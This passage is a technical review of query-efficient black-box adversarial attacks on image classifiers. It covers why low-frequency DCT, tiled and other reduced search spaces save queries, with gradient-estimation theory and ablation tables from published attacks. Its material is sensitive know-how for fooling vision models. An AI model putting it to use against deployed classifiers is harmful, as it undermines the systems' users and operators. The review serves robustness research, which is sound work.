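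In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) prefer to apply the DCT separately within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as JPEG does. The block DCT can put a different texture in each part of the image, whereas every pattern of the full-image DCT extends across all of it. A 224 by 224 channel has 784 blocks with 64 weights each. Keeping the lowest 2 by 2 frequencies in every block leaves 784 × 4 × 3 = 9,408 numbers across the three color channels. Keeping only the constant pattern leaves 2,352 and is exactly the same as tiling with 8-pixel tiles.

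Maho and colleagues state their reduction as a share of all the weights, so their 25% corresponds to r = ½ and leaves 37,632 dimensions. Using this share and the same optimizer for both, they measured an average l2 distortion after 1,000 queries of 9.93 for the block DCT and 21.23 for the full-image DCT. The number of dimensions is therefore only a limited guide to how useful a search space is.

Coarse-to-fine attacks use a sequence of grids. In the version Ughi and colleagues use, the perturbation is a sum,

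δ = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + D_L z_L,

and the attacker chooses each z while holding the earlier ones fixed. The first grid has 2 by 2 cells in each of three channels, or 12 numbers, and each later grid has four times as many as the one before: 48, 192, 768, 3,072, 12,288. If every grid subdivides the previous one, the sum is itself a perturbation on the finest grid. An attacker who gets through six levels has chosen 16,380 numbers in all, but her search space has 12,288 dimensions.

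### Few parameters, few pixels

An attacker can also reduce the number of parameters by leaving most of the image unchanged. She might change one pixel in each 4 by 4 cell, or every pixel in a single 56 by 56 region. Both choices have 9,408 parameters, but they change far fewer coordinates than tiles do.

| Parameterization of a 224 by 224 image | Parameters | Coordinates it can change |
|---|---|---|
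| Tiles of 4 by 4 pixels | 9,408 | 150,528 |
| Bilinear upsampling from 56 by 56 | 9,408 | 150,528 |
| Lowest 56 by 56 cosine patterns | 9,408 | 150,528 |
| 8 by 8 blocks, lowest 2 by 2 patterns in each | 9,408 | 150,528 |
| One pixel in each 4 by 4 cell | 9,408 | 9,408 |
| One region of 56 by 56 pixels | 9,408 | 9,408 |

The difference matters most under the l-infinity norm, which limits each coordinate separately. If every reachable coordinate moves by ε, the l2 length of the perturbation is ε times the square root of the number of coordinates moved. That gives 388ε for tiles and 97ε for the grid of single pixels. Under an l2 limit, the attacker can put the whole perturbation into a few pixels, so the single-pixel grid no longer has this disadvantage.

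In a severe test of this kind under the l-infinity norm, Ughi and colleagues let three targeted attacks change only the 1,000 pixels that differed most from their neighbours. The attacks still fooled a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 by 32 pixels. On ImageNet, where 1,000 pixels are at most about 1% of the picture, no attack succeeded within 15,000 queries.

Attacks that work through the pixels in groups, sometimes starting where the contrast is highest, do not restrict the search space. They eventually try every coordinate, so the grouping is part of the optimizer.

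Ughi and colleagues also describe random lifting, in which each parameter controls a set of pixels scattered over the image. As with tiles, each pixel takes its value from a single parameter, and the attack can change every pixel. But neighbouring pixels vary independently, so the perturbation looks like television static. If tiles beat random lifting with the same number of parameters, the advantage must come from grouping neighbouring pixels.

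### How much farther the nearest adversarial example is

Every adversarial perturbation in a subspace also lies in the full space, so the smallest one in the subspace cannot be smaller than the smallest one overall. Maho and colleagues expect an attack in a reduced space to lower its distortion faster at first but converge to a higher value.

This penalty depends on how much of the gradient lies in the subspace. If the decision boundary is roughly flat near the image, and a fraction ρ of the gradient's length lies inside the subspace, the l2 distance to the boundary grows by a factor of 1/ρ. Li and colleagues note that ρ is about √(m/n) for a random m-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space. A random subspace with 1/64 of the dimensions would put the boundary about eight times farther away.

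Guo and colleagues measured how much restricting perturbations to low frequencies hurts the Carlini-Wagner attack, a white-box method that minimises a margin loss plus a multiple of the perturbation's size. At each step, they applied the DCT to the pixel gradient and dropped the entries above the cutoff. Because the attacker has exact gradients, the results depend mostly on which perturbations the low-frequency space contains, and very little on how hard they are to find with queries. The last column of the table is the root mean squared error, converted to the scale from 0 to 255.

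| Fraction of frequencies kept per side | Dimensions | Success rate | Mean squared error | Typical change per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all) | 150,528 | 100% | 0.0000278 | 1.3 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 0.0000694 | 2.1 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 | 3.2 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 0.000156 | 3.2 |

With 1/64 of the dimensions, the attack still fooled the network on every image. The squared error was 2.5 times as large, which makes the perturbation about 1.6 times as long, compared with eight times for a random subspace. Guo and colleagues call these perturbations near-optimal. That is fair if the attacker only has to stay within a generous fixed limit on perturbation size, but if she wants the smallest possible perturbation, more queries won't remove the extra length.

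The space starts to become too small at 588 dimensions, where 4.5% of the attacks failed, and is clearly too small at 147. The error is slightly lower at 147 than at 588, even though the smaller space lies entirely inside the larger one. This is likely survivorship bias, since the hardest images are missing from the last row.

Guo and colleagues also tested random noise without an optimizer. They added noise of various sizes and frequency ranges to 1,000 ImageNet images and recorded how often a ResNet-50 network made a mistake. Noise of a given size caused the most mistakes when they kept about the lowest 1/8 of the frequencies per side, and the fewest when they kept all of them. Low frequencies therefore seem to contain a higher density of adversarial perturbations for this network, which is what an attacker with a limited number of queries needs.

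### Are adversarial perturbations low-frequency?

Guo and colleagues write that searches of the full space end almost exclusively in high-frequency solutions, but that low-frequency solutions also exist. They don't make the stronger claim that adversarial perturbations are low-frequency by nature. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) finds the wider literature contradictory, since some studies trace the weakness of networks to high frequencies and others report successful low-frequency attacks.

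Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether low frequencies specifically help or whether any reduction in dimension would do. They ran a white-box attack on ImageNet networks with four DCT masks, which kept low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. All four kept the same number of components, for instance 128 by 128 out of 299 by 299. The low-frequency mask always did best, so dimension alone cannot explain its advantage.

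The low-frequency attack also beat an attack with no mask when the network was adversarially trained, meaning that its training included adversarial examples. It succeeded more often both after a single step and in targeted attacks of ten steps. The unrestricted attack did better against an ordinary network. This doesn't rule out query savings on ordinary networks, because a white-box attacker gets the whole gradient at once and so gains little from having fewer dimensions. But it suggests that any benefit of low frequencies on ordinary networks comes from making the search easier.

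The result did not carry over to CIFAR-10. Against an adversarially trained network, the success rate fell from 54.6% with all 32 by 32 frequencies to 37.0% with the lowest 8 by 8 and 26.5% with the lowest 4 by 4. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the images, which lack a wide range of frequencies to choose from.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue instead that the most effective frequencies depend on the dataset. They ran projected gradient descent against networks trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and measured which frequencies in the perturbation most affected the output. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, these were high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted them lower. For ImageNet and TinyImageNet, they were already in the low to middle range, and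 adversarial training only concentrated them further. The pattern persisted with another architecture, with l2 attacks and when the images were shrunk before training, which suggests that image size isn't the explanation. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, also found that robustness depends strongly on the data. When they trained networks to rely on chosen frequency ranges, the same constraint led to very different robustness on different datasets, with gaps of up to 0.41 in accuracy under attack.

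Findings also conflict on whether adversarial training protects against low-frequency attacks. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, cites work in which the training moved the decision boundary away mainly in high-frequency directions and left networks exposed to low-frequency attacks. This fits what Sharma and colleagues saw on ImageNet. But when Maiya and colleagues attacked one frequency at a time, adversarial training on ImageNet improved robustness across the whole spectrum.

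Network architecture complicates matters further. Most of the networks above are convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters over the image. Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches and relate every patch to every other. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, made l-infinity perturbations for ImageNet images by projected gradient descent and then kept only their low or only their high frequencies. These are the accuracies with a limit of 0.01:

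| | No attack | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (a ResNet-50 variant) | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Transformer (ViT-B/16) | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |

The high-frequency part did nearly all the damage to the convolutional network and considerably less to the transformer. However, the two filters were very unequal in size. The low-pass filter kept 32 by 32 frequencies out of 224 by 224, about 2%, while the high-pass area was 192 by 192. Shao and colleagues also filtered perturbations that the attack had built using every frequency. Their test therefore shows which frequencies an unrestricted attack mainly relies on, but an attack that searched only low frequencies might have done better than the results in the second column.

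Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, found a similar division when they blurred adversarial images to different degrees. Attacks on convolutional networks depended on middle and high frequencies, while attacks on transformers depended on low and middle ones. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) likewise reports that transformers are especially vulnerable to low-frequency phase changes, which shift the waves that make up an image without changing their strength.

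By contrast, *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) reports that, for 1,000 ImageNet images, perturbations from DeepFool, which looks for a small change that crosses the decision boundary, were concentrated at low frequencies for two convolutional networks and spread over almost the whole spectrum for a transformer. Part of the conflict may come from the attacks. Maiya and colleagues point out that the sign step in projected gradient descent under the l-infinity norm turns some low-frequency content into high-frequency content. A perturbation can therefore look high-frequency even when the gradient behind it is smoother.

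Recent work fits the dataset explanation better than any universal rule. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that perturbations for an ordinary ImageNet transformer had less high-frequency content than those for its CIFAR-10 counterpart, though they were still strong in the middle range. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, using low-frequency, high-frequency and unrestricted pixel attacks. All three were highly effective, and the low-frequency attack succeeded on 79% of 400 samples at a perturbation limit of 8/255. A black-box attack can thus do well in a low-frequency space even where unrestricted attacks favour other frequencies, but the CIFAR-10 results are a reason to test that space on each new dataset.

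## Why a smaller search space can save queries

Even when a small search space contains many adversarial perturbations, it saves queries only if the attacker learns more from each query inside the space than outside it. For attacks that estimate a gradient, a short calculation shows when this happens.

### Estimating a gradient with no prior knowledge

*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas et al.) treats a score-based attack as a measurement problem. Each finite difference gives a slope, which is the inner product of a chosen direction with the unknown gradient g. Measuring k slopes gives k linear equations in n unknowns, where n is the number of coordinates in the image. With 100 directions and 150,528 coordinates, infinitely many gradients fit the measurements. The attacker wants a unit vector whose inner product with g is as large as possible on average.

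Least squares picks the shortest vector that fits. Let the rows of a matrix A be the directions, and let y = Ag be the list of measured slopes. The two estimates are then

least squares: Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

NES: Aᵀy

The extra factor in least squares corrects for overlap between the directions, which would otherwise cause some information to be counted twice. Random directions in high dimensions are almost perpendicular, so AAᵀ is close to the identity matrix and the correction changes little.

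Ilyas and colleagues turn this into a theorem for independent Gaussian directions. With probability at least 1 − p, the inner product of g with the least-squares estimate exceeds its inner product with the NES estimate by at most a constant times

√((k/n) log³(k/p)) ‖g‖².

The bound goes to zero if k stays fixed and n grows, but it is very loose at realistic sizes. For 300,000 coordinates and 100 queries, Ilyas and colleagues evaluate it at 1.25‖g‖². The difference can never exceed ‖g‖² even without the bound, because the least-squares inner product is at most ‖g‖² and the NES one is never negative. Ilyas and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as non-vacuous.

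A more direct calculation shows that the two methods nearly match. Cheng, Dong and colleagues, in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019), find that averaging over k random directions in n coordinates gives a squared cosine with the gradient of about k/(n + k − 1). Least squares gives k/n on average. For 100 directions and 150,528 coordinates, the two values differ by less than 0.1%.

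Least squares is also optimal under two further theorems. If the slopes carry Gaussian noise of equal size, it has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator. Ilyas and colleagues apply this theorem when there are as many measurements as coordinates. The second theorem covers the attacker's usual case, with k far below n, where least squares has the smallest variance among estimators that fit the measurements exactly. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) gives a version closer to what an attacker needs. If she knows the exact slopes along k directions, the unit vector in their span with the largest squared cosine with the gradient is the gradient's projection onto that span, scaled to length 1. The least-squares estimate is this projection before scaling.

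These theorems apply to an attacker who estimates one gradient at a time from directions chosen beforehand and has no other information about that gradient. They do not apply to random search, CMA-ES or Bayesian optimization, which choose their next query without estimating a gradient. Estimating the gradient before moving also takes more queries per step, and an attacker does not have to do it. Maho and colleagues point out that random coordinate descent, which moves after testing each direction, converges at essentially the same worst-case rate as ordinary gradient descent if the boundary is smooth and convex.

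### What attackers know about gradients in advance

The gradients of image classifiers have structure that an attacker can use. To measure it, Ilyas and colleagues took the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images, replaced the values in each square tile with their average, and compared the result with the original. Averaging within tiles projects the gradient onto the tile space, so the cosine similarity between the two versions equals ρ, the fraction of the gradient's length that lies in that space. They found that the similarity stayed relatively high even for large tiles.

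Li and colleagues report ρ = 0.5 for their reduced spaces with 1/16 of the dimensions. Such a space holds 25% of the gradient's squared length, compared with about 6% if the gradient had no structure.

Gradients also change slowly during an attack. In NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, successive gradients typically had a cosine similarity of 0.9. They stayed correlated when Ilyas and colleagues raised the l2 length of each step to 4.0, which is about the usual limit for the whole perturbation.

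They looked for sparsity, meaning a gradient with most of its length in a few components, but did not find it among individual pixels, in wavelets (small localised waves) or in the principal components of the gradients themselves. Compressed sensing, a family of methods for recovering a signal from few measurements, needs sparsity to improve on least squares. Without sparsity, the attacker has to decide beforehand which part of the space to search.

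### When restriction pays

Suppose the attacker measures slopes along k random, mutually perpendicular unit directions and uses the gradient's projection onto them as her estimate. She could extend these to a full set of n such directions. The squared cosines between the gradient and all n directions add up to 1, and each averages 1/n because no direction is special. The first k directions therefore capture k/n of the gradient's squared length on average, which is also the expected squared cosine between the gradient and her estimate.

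Now let her draw the directions from an m-dimensional subspace. The part of the gradient inside it has squared length ρ², as a share of the total, and her k directions capture k/m of that part:

full space: k/n

subspace: ρ²k/m, for k up to m

Dividing the second by the first gives ρ²n/m, so restriction improves the estimate only if ρ² is greater than m/n. In other words, the subspace has to contain a larger share of the gradient than of the dimensions.

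On average, a random subspace contains a share of the gradient's squared norm proportional to its dimension, so restricting the search to it neither improves nor worsens the gradient estimate. This is because choosing a random subspace and then random directions inside it gives the same distribution of directions as drawing them from the full space. A low-dimensional subspace improves the estimate only through alignment, the tendency of gradients to lie in that subspace.

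Cheng, Dong and colleagues derived a more general formula that also covers samplers which favour some directions without excluding the rest. Let C be the average of uuᵀ over the random unit directions u, and scale g to length 1. The squared cosine is then about

(gᵀCg)² / [(1 − 1/k) gᵀC²g + (1/k) gᵀCg].

For uniform sampling in a subspace, the squared cosine becomes ρ²k/(m + k − 1). The k − 1 in the denominator appears because the sampled directions can overlap. Its effect is negligible for thousands of dimensions, but it halves the squared cosine when m = k = 100.

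### A worked example

This example uses a 224 by 224 colour image, with n = 150,528, and a subspace of m = 9,408 dimensions. Li and colleagues used this subspace size for all three of their reduced spaces, and *GSBAᴷ* (2025), a score-based attack on a classifier's top K labels, still uses it for low-frequency DCT patterns. The example assumes ρ = 0.5, so ρ²n/m = 0.25 × 16 = 4. The table gives the square root of the expected squared cosine.

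| Directions measured | Full space | Subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.052 |
| 1,000 | 0.082 | 0.163 |
| 9,408 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 37,632 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 150,528 | 1 | 0.5 |

An attacker searching the subspace needs a quarter as many directions as one searching the full space to estimate the gradient equally accurately. After 9,408 directions, she has learned everything the subspace contains about the gradient, and the cosine similarity between her estimate and the true gradient stays at 0.5. An attacker in the full space reaches 0.5 after about 37,600 directions and then exceeds it. With a budget of 10,000 queries for the whole attack, neither attacker gets that far, so the 0.5 limit hardly matters.

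In the corrupted-sign test of Ilyas and colleagues, keeping 20% of the gradient's signs gives about 20% of the loss increase that the true gradient would give, as long as the loss is roughly linear. The signs of an estimate with a cosine of 0.2 do equally well if the entries of the gradient and its estimate behave like correlated Gaussian numbers. Reaching that cosine takes about 6,000 directions in the full space and 1,500 in the subspace. Attackers usually spread their queries over many less accurate steps instead.

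To get the full factor of four, the attacker has to measure fewer directions per step. Suppose she measured 400 in the full space. If she measures 100 in the subspace, each step is as accurate as before, and she makes a quarter of the queries. If she keeps measuring 400, her cosine doubles to about 0.10. Each fixed-length step then raises the loss about twice as much, so she needs half as many steps and saves only a factor of two. An experimenter who moves an attack to a smaller space without retuning it could therefore underestimate the benefit.

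The analysis of Cheng, Wu and Zhu supports using the squared cosine as the measure when the step length adapts to the measured slope. For a smooth convex function, their bound on the number of steps is inversely proportional to the expected squared cosine. If each step uses k random directions in the full space, the bound on total queries is proportional to n for any k. The loss in an attack is not convex, so these bounds are a guide to how the number of queries scales and don't guarantee the saving.

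### Memory can do as much as alignment

The tile structure justifies a smaller search space, while the similarity of successive gradients helps the optimizer. Cheng, Wu and Zhu analyse an attacker who adds one extra direction p to her k random ones. If p has squared cosine D with the gradient, the expected squared cosine of the estimate becomes

D + (1 − D) k/(n − 1).

The extra direction can be the attacker's previous gradient estimate. If successive gradients have a cosine of 0.9 and the change between them is unrelated to her errors, about 0.9² = 81% of her previous squared cosine carries over to the next step, and the new measurements add roughly k/n. The squared cosine then levels off at (k/n)/(1 − 0.81), about 5.3 times what the new measurements alone would give.

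On these rough figures, reusing past estimates helps slightly more in the worked example than moving to the smaller space. Doing both would multiply the gains, since new measurements in the subspace add ρ²k/m instead of k/n. The bandit attack of Ilyas and colleagues uses both kinds of structure. The theory therefore gives no general reason to expect the search space to matter more than the optimizer. Which matters more depends on how well the space is aligned and how much the optimizer already reuses past estimates.

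### Testing alignment

*Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) tested random subspaces on CIFAR-10, where images have only 3,072 coordinates. The bandit method was run on 1,000 images with at most 2,000 queries each. Once the subspace had more than about 500 dimensions, the failure rate and query counts barely changed. With 2,000 dimensions, the failure rate was about 10%, comparable to the rate in the full space.

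The break-even result predicts this flat curve. A random subspace should perform much like the full space until it becomes too small to contain a good enough perturbation, and at 500 dimensions it still holds about 40% of the gradient's length. Yan and colleagues took the curve as evidence that the problem has a lower dimension than it seems, but such a curve can occur without any special low-dimensional structure.

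Yan and colleagues then built subspaces from the gradients of up to nine other networks. These subspaces were better aligned with the target's gradient than random ones, and attacks in them failed less often. This supports the alignment argument, although the comparison was not fully matched, because they recalculated the network gradients as the attack progressed but kept each random subspace fixed.

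Shukla and colleagues ran a cleaner test of fixed subspaces in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. They changed only the basis and kept the number of dimensions almost the same. Low-frequency sine and cosine patterns had a significantly higher success rate than random vectors on ResNet-50 with an l2 limit of 20. This result and Sharma and colleagues' work with frequency masks are together good evidence that alignment matters on ImageNet.

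An attacker can also check the alignment for a particular image. Cheng, Dong and colleagues estimate ρ by measuring slopes along random unit directions. The average squared slope is ρ²‖g‖²/m for directions in the subspace and ‖g‖²/n for directions in the full space. Dividing the first by the second gives ρ²n/m, which is the predicted saving. With ten directions of each kind, this takes 21 queries, including one for the unperturbed image. Each average has a typical error of about 45%, so an attacker can usually distinguish a fourfold saving from none but can easily miss a small one.

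### Labels, curved losses and the l-infinity limit

The argument holds up well when the attacker sees only labels. If she starts from a point on the decision boundary and takes a small step, the label shows which side she has landed on, and so gives the sign of the slope in that direction. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, analysed an attack that uses signs in this way to shorten the distance to the boundary. With k perpendicular random directions, the expected squared cosine is

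(2(k − 1)/π + 1)/n.

For large k this is about 64% of the value with exact slopes, so the attacker needs about 57% more directions. The percentage increase is the same in a subspace, so the saving is still ρ²n/m. The attacker also needs queries to find the boundary, and a better-aligned space does not remove the need for these queries.

Li and colleagues reached a similar result for their own label-only attack. The expected cosine approaches cρ√(k/m) as the test steps shrink, with c between 2/π and 1. For 100 queries in the full space, they calculate a cosine of about 0.02. For a subspace with ρ = 0.5 and 1/16 of the dimensions, they report around 0.06. Their formula allows at most 0.052, however, and gives about 0.041 when c has its high-dimensional value of 0.8. The subspace therefore doubles the cosine, rather than tripling it as their reported figures imply.

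Finite differences are no longer exact when the loss is curved. Cheng, Wu and Zhu show that the error in a measured slope is at most Lh/2, where h is the step length and L limits how fast the gradient can change. The typical slope along a random direction is ‖g‖/√n in the full space and ρ‖g‖/√m in the subspace. In the worked example, the second is twice as large, so the same error is half as large relative to the slope. This is a small extra advantage of an aligned subspace. The larger slope also helps random search with small steps, because each random step typically changes the loss by twice as much.

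Curvature also affects how much restricting the search space lengthens perturbations. The flat approximation predicts perturbations twice as long at ρ = 0.5, but those in the white-box attacks of Guo and colleagues were only 1.6 times as long, in a space a quarter the size of the worked example's. Differences in networks and images may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that an attack can follow the boundary as it curves, while ρ describes the gradient at only one point.

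The theory fits l-infinity attacks less well. In these attacks, the attacker changes every pixel by up to ε, so the largest possible increase in a linear loss is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Positive and negative slopes within a tile cancel, so the achievable increase depends on how much of that sum remains, which ρ only approximates. The approximation is worst for attacks that start with large changes, because they leave the region where the loss is close to linear.

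### Optimizers that need few dimensions

Some optimizers, including Bayesian optimization and full CMA-ES, need a small search space even if it is badly aligned. For m coordinates, the CMA-ES covariance matrix has m² entries. At four bytes per entry, it takes about 91 gigabytes for 150,528 coordinates and 354 megabytes for 9,408. The work of factorising the matrix grows with m³, so the same reduction in coordinates cuts it by a factor of about 4,100.

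These are demands on computing resources, and they affect the number of queries only by determining which optimizers an attacker can use. A random subspace would reduce them just as much as tiles. So if CMA-ES works well with tiles but cannot run on pixels, that is weaker evidence of alignment than an improvement in NES, which runs in both spaces.

Even if the matrix fits in memory, the attacker may have too few queries to learn it. At 9,408 dimensions, the matrix has 44 million distinct entries, while a budget of 10,000 queries yields at most 10,000 scores. The search space would have to shrink to about 140 dimensions for the matrix to have fewer entries than that. This comparison is crude because CMA-ES can benefit from a partly learned matrix, but a space that small was often too restrictive even for the white-box attack of Guo and colleagues.

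## The same optimizer in different search spaces

Several papers measure how many queries a smaller search space saves by running the same optimizer there and on individual pixels, usually as an ablation of a new attack. The results range from clearly worse performance in the smaller space to about a fourfold reduction in queries.

### The bandit ablation

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues ran three untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with a budget of 10,000 queries: NES, the bandit attack on individual pixels, and the bandit attack on tiles of 6 by 6 pixels. Tiling reduces the search space from 268,203 coordinates to about 7,500. The last column below gives the share of the improvement from NES to the tiled bandit that comes from tiling. The rows for all images count each failure as 10,000 queries.

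| | NES, pixels | Bandit, pixels | Bandit, tiles | Share due to tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity: failure rate | 22.2% | 11.6% | 4.6% | 40% |
| l-infinity: average queries, images NES solved | 1,735 | 1,214 | 703 | 50% |
| l-infinity: average queries, all images | 3,570 | 2,730 | 1,530 | 59% |
| l2: failure rate | 34.4% | 30.4% | 15.5% | 79% |
| l2: average queries, images NES solved | 2,938 | 2,421 | 999 | 73% |
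| l2: average queries, all images | 5,370 | 4,910 | 3,120 | 80% |

The tiles and the optimizer contribute about equally under the l-infinity limit, but the tiles contribute about three quarters or more under l2. Averaging queries over only the images each attack solved would have hidden much of this. Under l-infinity, those averages are 1,735 queries for NES and 1,781 for the pixel bandit, so the new optimizer appears to give no benefit, even though it solved about half of the images that NES could not.

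The comparison between the two bandit attacks is fairly well controlled, because Ilyas and colleagues list a single set of settings for both. The comparison between NES and the pixel bandit is less controlled, because the bandit attack both retains its earlier gradient estimates and takes a step after every two queries, while NES under the l-infinity limit uses 100 queries per step.

The table also lacks NES with tiles, so the shares hold only for an attacker who changes the optimizer before adding tiles. Ilyas and colleagues' published code has separate switches for NES and tiling, so the missing run looks easy to add.

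The combined gain was much smaller on VGG16, which Ilyas and colleagues attacked under l2 with the settings they had tuned for Inception v3. The tiled bandit failed on 17.2% of the images and NES on 11.6%. On the images NES solved, the two needed almost the same number of queries, 1,219 and 1,244. Ilyas and colleagues did not run the pixel bandit on VGG16, so the poor result could come from the tiles, the optimizer or the settings.

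### NES in a smaller space

Guo and colleagues ran targeted NES attacks on ResNet-50 with pixel noise and with low-frequency noise, using an l-infinity limit of 0.03 and a limit of 100,000 queries. For the low-frequency noise, they kept the lowest half of the frequencies along each side of the image, or a quarter of the dimensions, and used this cutoff for all 1,000 images.

| | NES, pixels | NES, low frequencies |
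|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 94.7% | 98.6% |
| Median queries | 22,389 | 12,444 |
| Average queries | 31,879 | 17,558 |

Both the median and the average fell by a factor of 1.8. If the number of directions per step stays the same, the alignment argument predicts a reduction by roughly the ratio of the two cosines, ρ√(n/m). With a quarter of the dimensions, this ratio equals 2ρ, so it cannot exceed 2, and a factor of 1.8 corresponds to ρ = 0.9. That value is plausible for a space that keeps half of the frequencies in each direction, but the estimate is rough because the argument fits the l-infinity norm only loosely.

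*Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2020) later tested the combination missing from the bandit ablation, using low-frequency cosine (DCT) patterns instead of tiles. It ran both NES and the bandit attack on pixels and on these patterns, with 1,000 ImageNet images, a limit of 2,000 queries per image and a maximum l2 perturbation of 5. The table shows the success rates on ResNet-50, followed by the average queries over all images, with failures counted as 2,000.

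| Search space | NES | Bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Individual pixels | 52.0%, 1,521 | 54.1%, 1,306 |
| Random subspace | 50.7%, 1,511 | – |
| Tiles | – | 74.7%, 970 |
| Low-frequency DCT | 79.2%, 1,125 | 78.3%, 867 |

On ResNet-50, searching low frequencies instead of pixels saves 396 queries with NES and 439 with the bandit attack. Switching from NES to the bandit attack saves 215 queries on pixels and 258 on low frequencies. Averaged over the two orders in which these changes can be made, the search space accounts for 64% of the total saving on ResNet-50, 54% on VGG-16 and 61% on Inception v3. It also accounts for nearly all of the gain in success rate on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. On Inception v3, the bandit attack adds about 8 percentage points to the success rate in either space, and low frequencies add about 23 with either optimizer.

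These shares were measured with a tight query budget. Nearly half of the pixel attacks on ResNet-50 ran out of queries, and an image that would have needed 9,000 queries counts the same as one that would have needed 2,100, so the averages understate how many queries the better attacks save. The comparison also slightly favours the low-frequency space, because Li, Ji and colleagues chose its dimension separately for each network, using 100 other images. They chose 1,500 dimensions for ResNet-50, 2,000 for VGG-16 and 4,000 for Inception v3.

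The random subspace, which serves as a control, made almost no difference to NES on any of the three networks, as expected from the alignment argument. Such a small subspace did no harm because NES is similarly limited when it searches over pixels. It builds its perturbation by adding up the random directions it has tried, and at two queries per direction it can try only 1,000 of them within this budget. Its perturbation therefore stays close to a random subspace of at most 1,000 dimensions.

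Li, Ji and colleagues report that, with the bandit attack on VGG-16, searching low frequencies instead of tiles reduces the average number of queries by 9.6%, from 871 to 787. Compared with searching pixels, which takes 1,169 queries on average, the saving is 33%. The 9.6% looks small beside the other results because it compares one reduced space with another. The comparison is also uneven, because the tiles had 7,500 dimensions and kept their original size, while the low-frequency space had a dimension chosen for the network. On Inception v3, the advantage over tiles was only 2.4%.

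The paper's own attack also changes the optimizer. It randomly raises, lowers or keeps each cosine weight, favouring changes that have worked before. It averages 668 queries on ResNet-50, compared with 867 for the bandit.

### Attacks that see only the label

The largest saving comes from the boundary attack, which alternates steps of random noise with small moves towards the original picture. Guo and colleagues replaced the pixel noise with low-frequency noise and ran both versions as untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, with a limit of 30,000 queries. They counted an attack as successful once the mean squared error fell below 0.001, a typical pixel change of about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Low-frequency noise cut the median from 4,020 queries to 1,128, a factor of 3.6.

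The search space probably explains only part of the reduction in queries. The original attack makes two queries per iteration, one after adding the noise and one after moving towards the original image. Guo and colleagues fixed the size of the noise step in the low-frequency version, which halved the queries per iteration. If this change accounts for a factor of 2, the low frequencies account for the remaining factor of 1.8, the same as for NES. The exact match may be a coincidence, because the fixed step also changes how fast the attack converges.

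They also chose the frequency cutoff separately for each image, by starting several runs with different cutoffs and repeatedly dropping the less successful half. With a high cutoff, the perturbation shrank quickly for about 2,500 iterations and then stalled. Low cutoffs shrank it more slowly but eventually made it smaller. This reverses the usual expectation that a smaller search space is faster at first and worse in the end.

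HopSkipJump starts from a point on the decision boundary, submits many slightly displaced copies, and estimates the gradient from their labels. It then takes a step and returns to the boundary by binary search. In *QEBA*, Li and colleagues kept this loop but drew the displacements from different spaces. They compared the full pixel space with three reduced spaces, based on bilinear upsampling, low-frequency DCT patterns and principal components, each with 9,408 of the 150,528 dimensions. The table shows how many of their targeted attacks against ResNet-18 on ImageNet had reached a mean squared error of 0.001.

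| Search space | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Bilinear upsampling | 40% | 74% | 98% |
| Low-frequency DCT | 42% | 76% | 96% |
| Principal components | 36% | 74% | 98% |

Attacks in the reduced spaces do nearly as well with 10,000 queries as attacks in pixel space do with 20,000. At a stricter limit of 0.0001, they succeed on 20% to 32% of the images with 10,000 queries, while pixel-space attacks succeed on 28% with 20,000. Searching a reduced space therefore roughly halves the number of queries needed, which fits the earlier worked example, where a space of this size doubles the cosine.

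The test is too small to rank the three reduced spaces. It used 50 pairs of images, so a difference of two percentage points comes from a single pair. Their advantage over pixels is better supported, particularly because it appears at every budget. Li and colleagues found the same ordering on a face recognition network with 100 classes, but that network was so easy to fool that most success rates were close to 100%.

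In *SurFree*, Maho and colleagues present an attack that does not estimate a gradient. It draws one random direction at a time and looks for a boundary point closer to the original image, in the plane that contains this direction, the original image and the current adversarial image. They varied how the attack generates its directions, again on ResNet-18, and measured the average l2 distortion over 350 images.

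| Source of directions | After 100 queries | After 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 27.23 | 17.20 |
| Full-image DCT, lowest 50% of weights | 26.50 | 15.35 |
| Full-image DCT, lowest 25% | 32.08 | 21.23 |
| DCT in 8 by 8 blocks, lowest 50% | 19.49 | 10.69 |
| DCT in 8 by 8 blocks, lowest 25% | 18.26 | 9.93 |

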